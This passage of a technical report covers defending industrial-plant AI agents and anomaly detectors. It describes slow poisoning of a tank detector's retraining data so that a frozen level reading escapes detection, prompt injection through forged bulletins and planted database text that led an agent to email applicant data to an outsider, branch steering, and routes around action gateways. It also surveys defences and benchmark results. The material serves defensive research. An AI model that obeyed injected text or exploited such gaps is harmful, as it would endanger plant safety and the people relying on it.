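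The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector. In many of the tests on artificial signals, poisoning also took several times as much data as the original training set, which would give operators time to notice. Judging longer stretches of data at once made the detector harder to poison and lowered its average detection score by only 2 to 4 per cent. Running two detectors side by side helped more. In one test, an attacker needed 8 falsified samples to mislead a detector with a short time window, 5 for one with a long window, and 62 for both together.

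### How retraining can change what counts as normal

The tank's CUSUM test, for example, checks the level reading against the flow meters, with an allowance of 0.0003 m. If the reading freezes while the tank fills at 0.002 m per second, the test raises an alarm after about 29 seconds.

Now suppose that software recalculates the allowance every month from the historian. It takes the largest difference that stayed within the old allowance and adds 20 per cent, to leave room for ageing meters. Someone with access to the historian shifts a few level readings each month, so that the largest difference is always just below the limit. No alarm sounds, and after *n* retrainings the allowance is close to

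$$\delta_n = 0.0003 \times 1.2^n \text{ m}$$

| Retrainings | Allowance | Time to detect a frozen reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00030 m | 29 s |
| 3 | 0.00052 m | 34 s |
| 6 | 0.00090 m | 45 s |
| 9 | 0.00155 m | 111 s |
| 11 | 0.00223 m | Never |

Within a year, the tank could fill to its trip level while the reading stayed frozen, and the check would not go off. Anyone comparing each version with the one before would see an increase of only 20 per cent each time.

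A fixed reference set shows the total change. Engineers record the tank soon after calibrating the meters, add a stretch in which the level reading freezes, and store the recording where neither the agent nor the retraining software can alter it. Each new version must pass a test on this recording before it goes into use. If the limit for detecting the frozen reading is 35 seconds, the version from the fourth retraining fails because it takes 36 seconds. The recording must include the frozen reading because every version in the table would pass a test on normal operation alone.

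### Telling poisoning from honest drift

A failed test doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the data. Ordinary drift, such as that of a slowly clogging flow meter, could cause the same widening. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring, and industrial equipment drifts as it ages.

Plants retrain detectors because of drift, so refusing every new version isn't a solution. Software can't always identify the cause of a change in readings from the data either. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) explains that readings during a transition mix the old normal pattern with the new one, which makes them hard to distinguish from a real anomaly. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) addresses a version of this problem in water networks, where chlorine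 sensors need frequent recalibration. Its method uses two thresholds to separate sensor offsets from contamination, and it outperformed other methods on two realistic networks. An intruder who imitated an ordinary offset might still get past it.

At the tank, engineers can distinguish a clogging meter from an altered historian by testing the meter's calibration and comparing the historian with a separate copy of the PLC's readings. If the meter is clogging, the test will show it and the same growing differences will appear in both records. If someone altered the historian, the two records will not match. Differences that stop just short of the detector's limit every month are also suspicious, because clogging does not depend on that limit.

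Tampering with the sensor itself is harder to distinguish from wear, because the two copies of its readings will agree. In either case, the engineers should repair the sensor and keep its bad readings out of the training data. If the process itself has changed, they can approve a new reference set, record the reason and keep the old set.

### Protecting and restoring stored data

The first safeguard is to restrict write access. The historian should accept readings only from the software that collects them and should add corrections as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. An agent can suggest changes to the maintenance library without having permission to make them.

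Each record also needs to show who or what created it, when, and from which source. In agent memory, these details have to stay attached to the information. If the agent writes a note after reading an unsigned work order, the note should have the work order's low level of trust, not the agent's own.

Low-trust notes should also expire. For example, a note from a chat message saying that the second outlet pump is running might lapse at the end of the shift unless a measurement confirms it. A pump capacity from the manufacturer's signed data sheet can stay until the next revision.

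Signed versions protect larger items, such as a training set, a trained model or a simulator. An engineer approves and signs a version, and the plant's software loads only files that match the signature. This would stop someone from quietly changing the tank's floor area after approval. It wouldn't help if the area was already wrong when the engineer signed, so the plant also needs to compare stored data with a separate trusted source, such as the manufacturer's original manual or the PLC's readings.

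Restoring an earlier version works only if the plant has kept one from before the alteration. If the plant stores only the last six monthly versions of the tank's detector, all six would already be too tolerant after the eleventh retraining. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes a way to trace a bad action to the memory entries that contributed to it, which could help investigators date the first alteration.

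The plant also has to clean every store that the alteration reached. Matsuoka warns that replacing a model leaves poisoned memory and add-on software in place. At the tank, restoring the original detector but not the historian would solve the problem for only a few months, because the next retrainings would use the same altered records.

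## Limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do

Even if a plant protects its stored records, its agents still have to read text written by outsiders. The tank's agent needs the pump manufacturer's bulletins, and one of them may be forged. The plant can accept this risk if agents use outside text only as information, and the text can never expand what they are allowed to do. The tank's agent can take the outlet pump's capacity from a bulletin, but the bulletin shouldn't be able to add an action that the operator's request didn't call for.

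Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A plant could apply this literally by withdrawing the agent's access to the inflow setpoint whenever the agent opens a bulletin. A forged order would then have no effect, but the agent also couldn't act on a genuine correction to the pump's capacity. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that let an agent use the facts in a document without following its orders.

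### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, or filter its inputs for suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't limit the damage when one does.

Aljumaily and colleagues compared these defences with a check outside the model, using the same two small models as before. A warning in the prompt reduced the share of injections the smaller model followed only from 67 to 65 per cent, but reduced the larger model's share from 86 to 55 per cent. Marking the outside text and adding a detector brought the rates down to 12 and 0 per cent, but the attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the defence, whereas a determined outsider would.

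The outside check allowed only actions that the user's task required. Both models still attempted the attacker's action in most runs, but the check let through 1.3 per cent of attacks on one model and 7.7 per cent on the other. A filter can reduce the number of attempts that reach such a check, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard that prevents a forged bulletin from affecting the inlet valve.

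Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower tasks. This is easier in a plant than in an office, since the tank's agent, for example, doesn't need to browse the web or write software.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Suppose the operator asks the agent to look up the outlet pump's capacity in the latest bulletin and set the inflow to match. Before it opens anything, the agent writes a plan:

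1. Fetch the latest bulletin for the outlet pump.
2. Find the pump's capacity in cubic metres per second.
3. If the capacity is between 0 and 0.06, request an inflow equal to it. Otherwise, ask the operator.

Ordinary software then carries out the steps. If the bulletin contains an order to stop the outlet pump, the order has no effect, because no step in the plan stops the pump.

The plan sets which actions the agent takes, but not the values those actions use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's text.

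### Giving the text to a model without tools

The second step of the plan needs a language model, because manufacturers word their bulletins differently. If the model that plans the work also read the bulletin, the forged text could influence its next plan. The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but it never sees the bulletin. A quarantined model reads the bulletin and has no tools.

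The quarantined model stores its answer under a name, such as "capacity". The privileged model can use that name in a plan without receiving the value, and ordinary software fills in the value when the step runs. The software can also require the answer to be a single number, so that it can't contain a written instruction.

A forger can still deceive the quarantined model. An order to run the inflow at its maximum can't succeed directly, but it might lead the model to report a false capacity of 0.06.

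### Tracking where each value came from

Software can reduce this risk by labelling each value with its origin and checking the label before a tool uses the value. For example, the plant might accept a pump capacity only from a document signed by the manufacturer. *SPA* (2026) specifies that a value that depends on several sources takes the lowest level of trust among them. If the agent multiplies a capacity from an unsigned bulletin by the operator's safety factor of 0.95, the result is no more trustworthy than the bulletin.

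The CaMeL system (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed plan, a quarantined model and origin labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan as a short Python program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks what each value depends on, and checks security policies before every tool call. CaMeL trusts the tool descriptions, so a supplier who put an instruction in one could still influence the plan.

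*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan as it works. Before the task starts, a separate model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as the account number for a payment. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software looks for the value in those sources and blocks the action if it isn't there. Rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker, because the software checks only the value and the permitted sources.

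ROPE suits copied values better than calculated ones. An inflow of 0.038, calculated as 95 per cent of the pump's true capacity, may not appear in any document, so the software would have to refuse it or exempt the inflow from the check. CaMeL's interpreter can follow the calculation, so it suits setpoints better.

Labels are much harder to follow through a language model than through a program. According to *Kairos* (2026), tracking individual values through a model's inference remains an open problem, so some systems give everything in the agent's context a single label. In those systems, one unsigned bulletin lowers the trust level of everything the agent writes next, even a setpoint it took from the operator's message.

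This spread is called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents doing tasks of 20 tool calls each. Their labels marked sensitive information, but a label for untrusted information would spread in the same way. When four calls introduced a label, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher if all messages went through a coordinator than if the agents that needed to communicate were linked directly.

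Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, but it can add many more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement stopped label creep completely, so a plant needs a safe way to mark a value as more trusted. For the tank, an engineer could compare the bulletin with the manufacturer's original and approve the capacity.

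### One forged bulletin

The table shows how the forged bulletin moves through the three-step plan, first without origin labels and then with a rule that the capacity must come from a document signed by the manufacturer. The pump's true capacity is 0.04.

| Content of the bulletin | Fixed plan and quarantined model | With the origin rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Order to stop the outlet pump | Blocked, because the plan has no such step | Blocked |
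| Capacity of 6.0 | Blocked by the range check in step 3 | Blocked |
| Capacity of 0.06, unsigned | Passes | Blocked |
| Capacity of 0.06, signed by the manufacturer | Passes | Passes |

In the last row, the manufacturer may have made a typo, or an intruder may have used its signing key. The agent requests an inflow of 0.06, and the tank fills to its trip level. Every step works as designed, because the plan allows the agent to use this field and the rule allows this source to fill it. Detecting the error requires a comparison with the pump's measured flow.

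The origin rule also blocks correct information. If the manufacturer publishes a true capacity in an unsigned bulletin, the agent can't use it. Ma and colleagues saw the same problem when a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill. The account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE blocked a legitimate payment.

A false statement can also affect which of the plan's allowed actions the agent takes. Suppose a plan sets the inflow to 0.06 if both outlet pumps are running and to 0.04 otherwise. An attacker who forges a shift note reporting that both are running can get the higher flow without adding an action to the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The plan should take the pumps' status from the PLC, not from a note.

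### Attack success, completed tasks and cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on office tasks such as email, banking and travel, with several agents sharing the work. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration, without adding any security policies to CaMeL. The last column shows results for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL for teams of agents.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
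|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL helped two older models a lot but the two strongest only a little, since they already resisted nearly all of these attacks. Even so, the strongest models aren't safe on their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large competition with adaptive attackers in which every frontier model tested failed at least some of the time.

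With CaMeL applied to each agent, attacks still succeeded only when one agent passed text to another. In a separate demonstration with three agents, a coordinator fetched job applicants' details from a database and asked a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. The coordinator treated this instruction as data but included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to the outsider.

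Multi-CaMeL splits each request into instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects instructions that depend on anything a tool returned. At the tank, a maintenance agent could ask the tank's agent to review the pump's capacity and attach the bulletin as data, so the bulletin's text would never become part of the instructions. The interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, so the current software is weaker than the design. The proof also covers only teams where each agent takes requests from a single superior.

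Agents complete fewer tasks with these protections. On a benchmark of 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, such as identifying which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

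Most failures occurred because the model had to write the program before seeing any data. If a result showed that the task needed another step, the program couldn't add it. Sometimes an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period instead, and the program continued. In a plant, the program could then set the inflow using the wrong pump's capacity, so it should check the equipment number and date of everything it receives.

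How much a defence reduces task completion depends heavily on the task. Aljumaily and colleagues cite the original result for CaMeL, in which an agent using it completed 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office work, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without it. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, whose tasks require an agent to change its plan, and it completed none of them. With ROPE, attacks succeeded between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of the time on four models, and agents completed up to 84 per cent as many tasks as they did without a defence. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7 per cent of tasks with ROPE, 46.7 per cent without a defence, and 18.3 per cent with DRIFT, the next best of the strong defences. All four models are old, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the completion rates.

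Agents that operate software through its screens are harder to protect. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write alternatives for many possible screens. The plans contained an average of 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo, and the adapted system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. This is another reason to give an agent in a plant a few narrow tools instead of access to software screens.

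CaMeL also slows agents down. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 105 to 165 seconds per AgentDojo task with CaMeL on two models, at least ten times as long as without a defence. If the tank's outlet pump stopped at full inflow, an agent that needed 165 seconds would use nearly all the time between the alarm and the trip, so fast responses should stay with conventional controls. For planned changes, the delay and the lost tasks seem acceptable, since an operator can take over when the agent can't finish a task.

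### Least privilege in a plant

A plant also needs to limit the damage if its separation of instructions and data fails. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access that its current task requires. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on applying this principle to AI agents. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, the centre recommends a distinct identity for each agent, credentials limited to the task and short-lived where possible, and networks that deny connections by default. It also warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. The advice is for computing in general, but it is easy to apply to OT.

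If the tank's agent has its own identity, the log shows whether the agent or an operator changed the inflow, and the plant can block the agent without locking anyone else out. The agent should have read-only access by default, since it doesn't need to change a setpoint to study bulletins overnight. When an operator asks for a change, the plant's software can issue a credential that covers only the inflow and expires after ten minutes. A forged bulletin that the agent reads the next day can't lead to a change, although one it reads within those ten minutes still could.

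An agent can read plant data without connecting to the OT network. Software inside that network can send copies of the readings to a database on the business side, while the firewall blocks connections in the other direction. An agent that only analyses data then has no route to the controllers, even if an outsider hijacks it. The copies are slightly old, and they include any false readings stored in the historian.

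An agent that may change setpoints should have only one way to do so. It can submit each request to a gateway that holds the credentials for the PLC, so that the agent never has them. The PLC's network should accept setpoint changes only from this gateway and the operators' own controls.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) shows why installing the gateway isn't enough. A gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, but the agent's software might also open a network connection directly or leave a program running in the background. The paper lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. By its analysis, five of them bypass every control considered except those in the core of the operating system, though the tests covered only four of the paths. At the tank, the firewall has to close the other routes to the PLC.

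### GE Vernova's assistant at two gas plants

The turbine manufacturer GE Vernova has gone further in confining a language model. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that helps engineers at two gas-fired power plants investigate alarms and emergency shutdowns. To find out why a turbine tripped, an engineer has to trace the signal back through the control logic, which can take hours. The assistant traces the signal using a map of the logic, which at one site covers seven controllers and has about 221,000 points.

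The software supports eight operations on the map, such as finding what feeds a signal or tracing it upstream. Fixed rules match the engineer's question to one of these operations where possible. Otherwise, a language model picks an operation or rejects the question as unsupported. Conventional software then looks up the equipment names, asks the engineer to choose if a name is ambiguous, and runs the search within set limits. The language model explains the result but can't alter the map the engineer sees.

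The design resembles what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call an action selector, in which the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions. Everything runs on one server at the plant because site rules forbid sending the data out. The assistant can read the alarm server and the historian but can't write to the control system. Text hidden in a signal's description might still distort the assistant's explanation, but it couldn't start a new search or move a valve.

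Fu and Gabriel chose this design for accuracy and cost, and they report no tests with injected text. They compared the design with an earlier prototype in which an agent decided which searches to run and when to stop. Both used the same language model and were run on 40 questions, three times each.

| Measure | Agent plans the searches | Fixed software runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Score for correct answers | 85% | 94% |
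| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Response time exceeded by 5% of questions | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Average text processed per question | 24,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word. The fixed software also found the same points in the map every time, whereas the agent got different results between runs and sometimes answered without searching. The more restricted design was faster, cheaper and more accurate in this case. That won't hold for every task, because Fu and Gabriel could list all the useful operations in advance. The questions came from templates and concerned the area around a single alarm, and another language model graded the answers.

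Fu and Gabriel also replayed a real trip from October 2025 at a unit where the assistant is installed. The map led from the trip signal to a condition that compares a valve's commanded position with its measured one. A separate tool then checked the historian and found that the command had dropped from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97. The plant's measurements were needed to establish the actual cause because the map shows only possible ones. Site rules keep usage records inside the plants, so they have no figures on whether the assistant shortens investigations or reduces downtime.

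## Checking a proposed action before it reaches the plant

GE Vernova's assistant can't change a setpoint, but the tank's agent can, and it may choose a bad one even if no forged text reaches it. An action gate is a check outside the AI model that every proposed command must pass before it reaches the plant. The gate examines the command and the state of the plant, so it works the same way whether the command resulted from forgery, a false reading or the agent's own error.

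### From a list of commands to a prediction

Suppose the tank's level is 3.0 m, the inflow and outflow are both 0.04 cubic metres per second, and the agent asks to raise the inflow to 0.06. A gate could apply six checks, starting with the simplest.

| Check | Rule for the tank | A request that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted command | The agent may change only the inflow setpoint | Raise the alarm limit to 4.4 m |
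| Range | Inflow between 0 and 0.06 | Inflow of 0.6 |
| Rate of change | At most 0.02 in ten minutes | From 0.02 to 0.06 in one step |
| Plant mode | No changes while an operator controls the tank by hand | Any new inflow during manual control |
| Required evidence | A level reading from the PLC, less than ten seconds old | An increase based only on a chat message |
| Predicted consequence | At least five minutes before the trip if the outflow stops | Inflow of 0.06 at a level of 3.0 m |

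The request for 0.06 passes the first five checks if the tank is in automatic control and the agent supplies a fresh reading. The sixth check needs a calculation. Below the trip at 4.5 m, the tank has room for another 15 cubic metres. If the outflow stops and 300 seconds must remain, the inflow can be at most

$$Q_{in} \le \frac{A\,(4.5-h)}{T} = \frac{10 \times (4.5-3.0)}{300} = 0.05$$

An inflow of 0.06 would fill the space in 250 seconds, so the gate rejects it. The operator gets the full five minutes only if an alarm reports the pump failure immediately. With an inflow of 0.05, the level alarm at 3.5 m would sound 100 seconds after the failure.

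The limit falls as the tank fills. If the gate allows an inflow of 0.05 and the outflow stays at 0.04, the level reaches 3.3 m after five minutes, and the limit at that level is 0.04. An approved setpoint can therefore come to exceed the limit, so the gate has to keep checking the setpoint in force as well as each new request.

The first five checks need little computation because they use only lists, limits and current readings. Predicting the action's consequence takes one line of arithmetic for a tank but may take a full simulation for a chemical plant.

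### Safety filters

A gate that refuses 0.06 leaves the inflow at 0.04, although 0.05 would have been acceptable. A safety filter instead replaces the request with the closest acceptable command. Let *b* be the distance to the limit, which for the tank is 4.5 − *h*. For a requested command *u*<sub>req</sub>, the filter chooses

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha b$$

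The inequality limits how fast the distance can shrink. Far from the limit, the plant may move towards it quickly. At the limit, where *b* is zero, the plant may not move any further in that direction. If the inequality always holds, then

$$b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

and the right-hand side never reaches zero, so the plant never reaches the limit. Control engineers call *b* a control barrier function.

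In the worst case for the tank there is no outflow, and *b* shrinks by *Q*<sub>in</sub>/10 per second. The inequality then becomes

$$Q_{in} \le 10\,\alpha\,(4.5-h)$$

With *α* = 1/300 per second, this is exactly the five-minute rule, and the filter changes the request from 0.06 to 0.05. If the outlet pump fails and the filter keeps recalculating, it reduces the inflow as the tank fills. The level reaches 3.95 m after five minutes and 4.30 m after ten, and it approaches 4.5 m but does not reach it.

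This guarantee depends on the model being right and on an acceptable command always existing. The tank always has one because the PLC can close the inlet, but a reactor that is already overheating may have none. Changing a command can also spoil an otherwise sound plan. If an agent asked for an inflow and an outflow of 0.06 together, and the filter cut only the inflow, the tank would slowly drain. The filter has to check such commands together, and the agent has to be told what the filter changed.

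### Simplex

The Simplex architecture goes further and replaces the controller. It lets an advanced controller that is hard to verify run only while a trusted decision module can keep the plant safe or hand control to a verified fallback, as *ADMITBench* summarises it (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026). A variant called Black-Box Simplex covers controllers whose internals nobody can inspect, so it suits a language model.

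The decision module has to switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover. At the tank, the simpler controller might just close the inlet. If the module checks the level every 10 seconds and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, the level could keep rising for 30 seconds. With an inflow of 0.06 and no outflow, it could rise by 0.006 m per second, or 0.18 m in all. The module must therefore switch at 4.32 m at the latest.

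Under the five-minute rule, the agent couldn't keep even the normal inflow of 0.04 once the level was above 3.3 m. Simplex gives the agent much more freedom because it allows half a minute for an automatic valve to respond, rather than five minutes for a person. But if the valve sticks when the level is at 4.32 m, there is almost no time to do anything else, so a plant might reasonably use both.

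### The ADMIT checks

Rules for a real plant must also cover procedures, authority and evidence, so Misra and colleagues developed a set of checks called ADMIT. The agent records the proposed action, the fault it suspects, the evidence, the checks it has made and how to reverse the action. This record must pass five gates.

| Gate | What it checks | A failure at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and refers to real equipment and rules | It names a pump that doesn't exist |
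| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state | It cites yesterday's level |
| T2 | The record identifies the hazard that matters | It raises the inflow without considering overflow |
| T3 | Authority, plant mode, procedure and reversibility | It skips a required check of the outlet pump |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences are acceptable | The tank trips within 30 minutes |

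A record that fails any gate receives no overall score, so a clear explanation and a large saving can't make up for a missing safety check, as they could in an ordinary weighted average. ADMIT also treats holding, checking further and asking a person as legitimate actions, so an agent with poor evidence can pass without changing anything.

The checks assess the diagnosis and the action separately, because an agent might correctly work out that an outlet pump has failed and then respond in a way that the plant's procedure forbids. Misra and colleagues stress that a pass means only that one record satisfied one version of one plant's rules. Software applies the rules identically every time, but the people who wrote them may have made mistakes.

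### OperAItor's simulated plant

ADMITBench scores proposals without connecting them to a plant. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) puts the same gates between language-model agents and a simulated chemical plant. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the liquid. The plant makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps with one pump in each pair on standby, and 11 protective interlocks, six of which stop the whole plant.

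The agent works above the ordinary controllers. It may change setpoints within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start a standby pump or operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, but it can't alter or bypass an interlock. Even a simple fallback needs thought in this plant. At the first high-pressure limit, the interlock stops the heating but leaves the feed on, because the incoming liquid and the reaction absorb heat. Closing the inlet, as at the tank, would remove that cooling.

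The 20 test scenarios consist of ten single faults and ten combinations of two or three. They include failed pumps, restricted valves, a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, a leak and a loss of cooling. The researchers tested four small language models with five methods of validation:

- **None:** The software sends the first command that has a valid form and range.
- **Language-model judge:** A second call to the same model reviews the proposal.
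- **Digital twin:** A copy of the simulated plant runs for 30 minutes with each proposal. If none restores normal operation, the software can choose the one that improves most on doing nothing.
- **ADMIT T0–T3:** Fixed rules check the record, without a simulation.
- **ADMIT T0–T4:** A 30-minute simulation follows the fixed rules.

For the ADMIT methods, the software compiles its own list of measurements, alarms and pump states. The agent has to cite entries from that list, and a language model's diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. This prevents an agent from justifying an action with a fault it invented.

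T4 rejects a proposal if the simulated plant crosses a protective limit. It also rejects one that leaves the plant's smallest safety margin more than 0.2 lower than doing nothing would, where the margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. For the tank, the margin would be

$$m = \frac{4.5-h}{4.5-3.0}$$

With an outflow of 0.04, an inflow of 0.041 would lower the margin to 0.88 in half an hour and pass the check, while an inflow of 0.042 would lower it to 0.76 and fail.

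That is stricter than the five-minute rule, but it covers a different danger. The simulation includes only faults already present. If the level is steady at 3.4 m with both flows at 0.04, T4 detects no problem, even though a pump failure would leave only 275 seconds before the trip.

### What validation changed in OperAItor

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows the number of stops with each agent and, in brackets, the average time per decision. In the first row, the agent could act every five minutes while a fault persisted. In the other rows, it acted once for each fault and again only after a new high-priority alarm or pump failure.

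| Agent | None | Judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

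For the three larger models in the last four rows, agents had 5 to 8 stops with validation, and each model had 7 without it. Most of the improvement from the baseline of 18 therefore came from having an agent, with or without validation. The baseline was also easy to improve on, because nobody in it responded to alarms. In many cases the agent prevented a stop by starting a standby pump, which a fixed rule could also do.

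Validation seems to have helped more when the agent could act repeatedly and so had more chances to make things worse. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking. The unvalidated agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped at 23 minutes instead of 46. Validation with the digital twin led to a lower feed rate and a higher temperature target at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

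The judge was less reliable, as expected when a model reviews its own work. It let through some harmful proposals and rejected some useful ones. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did worse with the judge than with no validation.

The fixed rules reduced Llama's stops from 13 to 7, the largest effect in the study. Blocking bad commands doesn't explain all of this reduction. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unvalidated agent did nothing, but with T0–T3 it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback after each rejection may have guided the model towards a useful action, but note that their experiments can't separate this effect from that of the gates.

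A more demanding check did not always work better either. Adding the simulation to the fixed rules raised Llama's stops from 7 to 9 and GPT-5 nano's from 5 to 7. The researchers ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. They also estimated that, with the three larger models, validated agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss. About 90 per cent of that loss is an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the savings mostly reflect the number of stops.

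In the four scenarios where the column's condenser lost cooling, a separate search found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. The best an agent could do in these scenarios was ask for help or prepare for a controlled shutdown.

The times in the table matter because the researchers paused the simulated plant while the agent and the gate were working. The fastest fault, failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column, stops the plant in about seven minutes. Mistral with the digital twin took almost that long on average to decide. In a running plant, a correct action would often have arrived too late.

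### Gated agents in other simulated plants

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a predictive gate for an AI agent that supervises a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes target purities for the column's two products. Before applying a change, software simulates the next 30 minutes on a copy of the plant and checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the copy breaks a limit, the software keeps the last accepted targets.

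After a sudden increase in feed, the agent sometimes kept lowering its purity target to match the falling purity of the product. At one operating point, this happened in 6 of 10 runs. The gate accepted the first changes because each was small and harmless within 30 minutes. By the time the gate started blocking changes, the last accepted target was already too low, so the product stayed off specification.

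Rosenthal also tried adding one instruction to the agent's prompt that clarified the goal. No agent then followed the falling purity in ten runs.

| Set-up | Median purity error over the run |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, no gate | 6.40 |
| Original prompt, with the gate | 0.49 |
| Clearer prompt, no gate | 0.13 |

The gate prevented the worst outcomes, but fixing the agent worked better for this failure. This supports doing both, since nobody can foresee every ambiguity in a prompt.

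Most of the gate's 590 blocks had little to do with the agent. In 534 cases, the gate intervened because the target purity of 99 per cent was also the upper safety limit, so a tiny overshoot by the ordinary controller was enough to trigger a block. At one operating point, the gate rejected the operator's own specification at the first step, and all 50 runs ended there because no earlier accepted target existed. Engineers need to leave a margin between the plant's normal operating range and the gate's limits.

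A language model isn't the right controller for every task, even if its proposed actions are checked perfectly. The agent's error was about a third of a conventional predictive controller's when the column started away from its target, but about ten times the conventional controller's when the column was already on target and the feed changed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, tested a check that used an incorrect model of the plant. Roll-to-roll machines pass a long sheet of film or paper over a series of rollers at a controlled tension. The language model adjusts the tuning of an ordinary controller and doesn't choose setpoints. Software accepts a new tuning only if it respects the motor limits in a simulation, performs better than the old one and still works when the machine's properties vary. The paper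 calls this check a safety filter, although it only approves or rejects proposals without altering them.

Li and colleagues gave the gate a model whose parameters were wrong by 8.3 to 50 per cent. Although the paper's abstract describes a laboratory-scale system, they used a second simulation in place of the machine and leave tests on hardware for later. The first controller had a typical tension error of 0.38 newtons in the model and 2.36 newtons on the simulated machine. After two rounds of adjustment, the error on the simulated machine fell to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a conventional predictive controller. The inaccurate model was still good enough to guide improvement, but it had understated the first controller's error by a factor of six, which would be dangerous on a real machine running close to a limit.

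An earlier framework from the Imperial College group shows that success can depend heavily on the model, even with the same checks in place. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework on a simulated unit with four mixing tanks. Software checked each plan against interlocks, operating limits and a simulation, with a fallback like that of the group's 2025 agent. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs, and GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of these two old models, succeeded in 51. GPT-4o-mini never left out a device that the recovery needed, but it sometimes added one that the plan had excluded, such as a main pump that was already failing.

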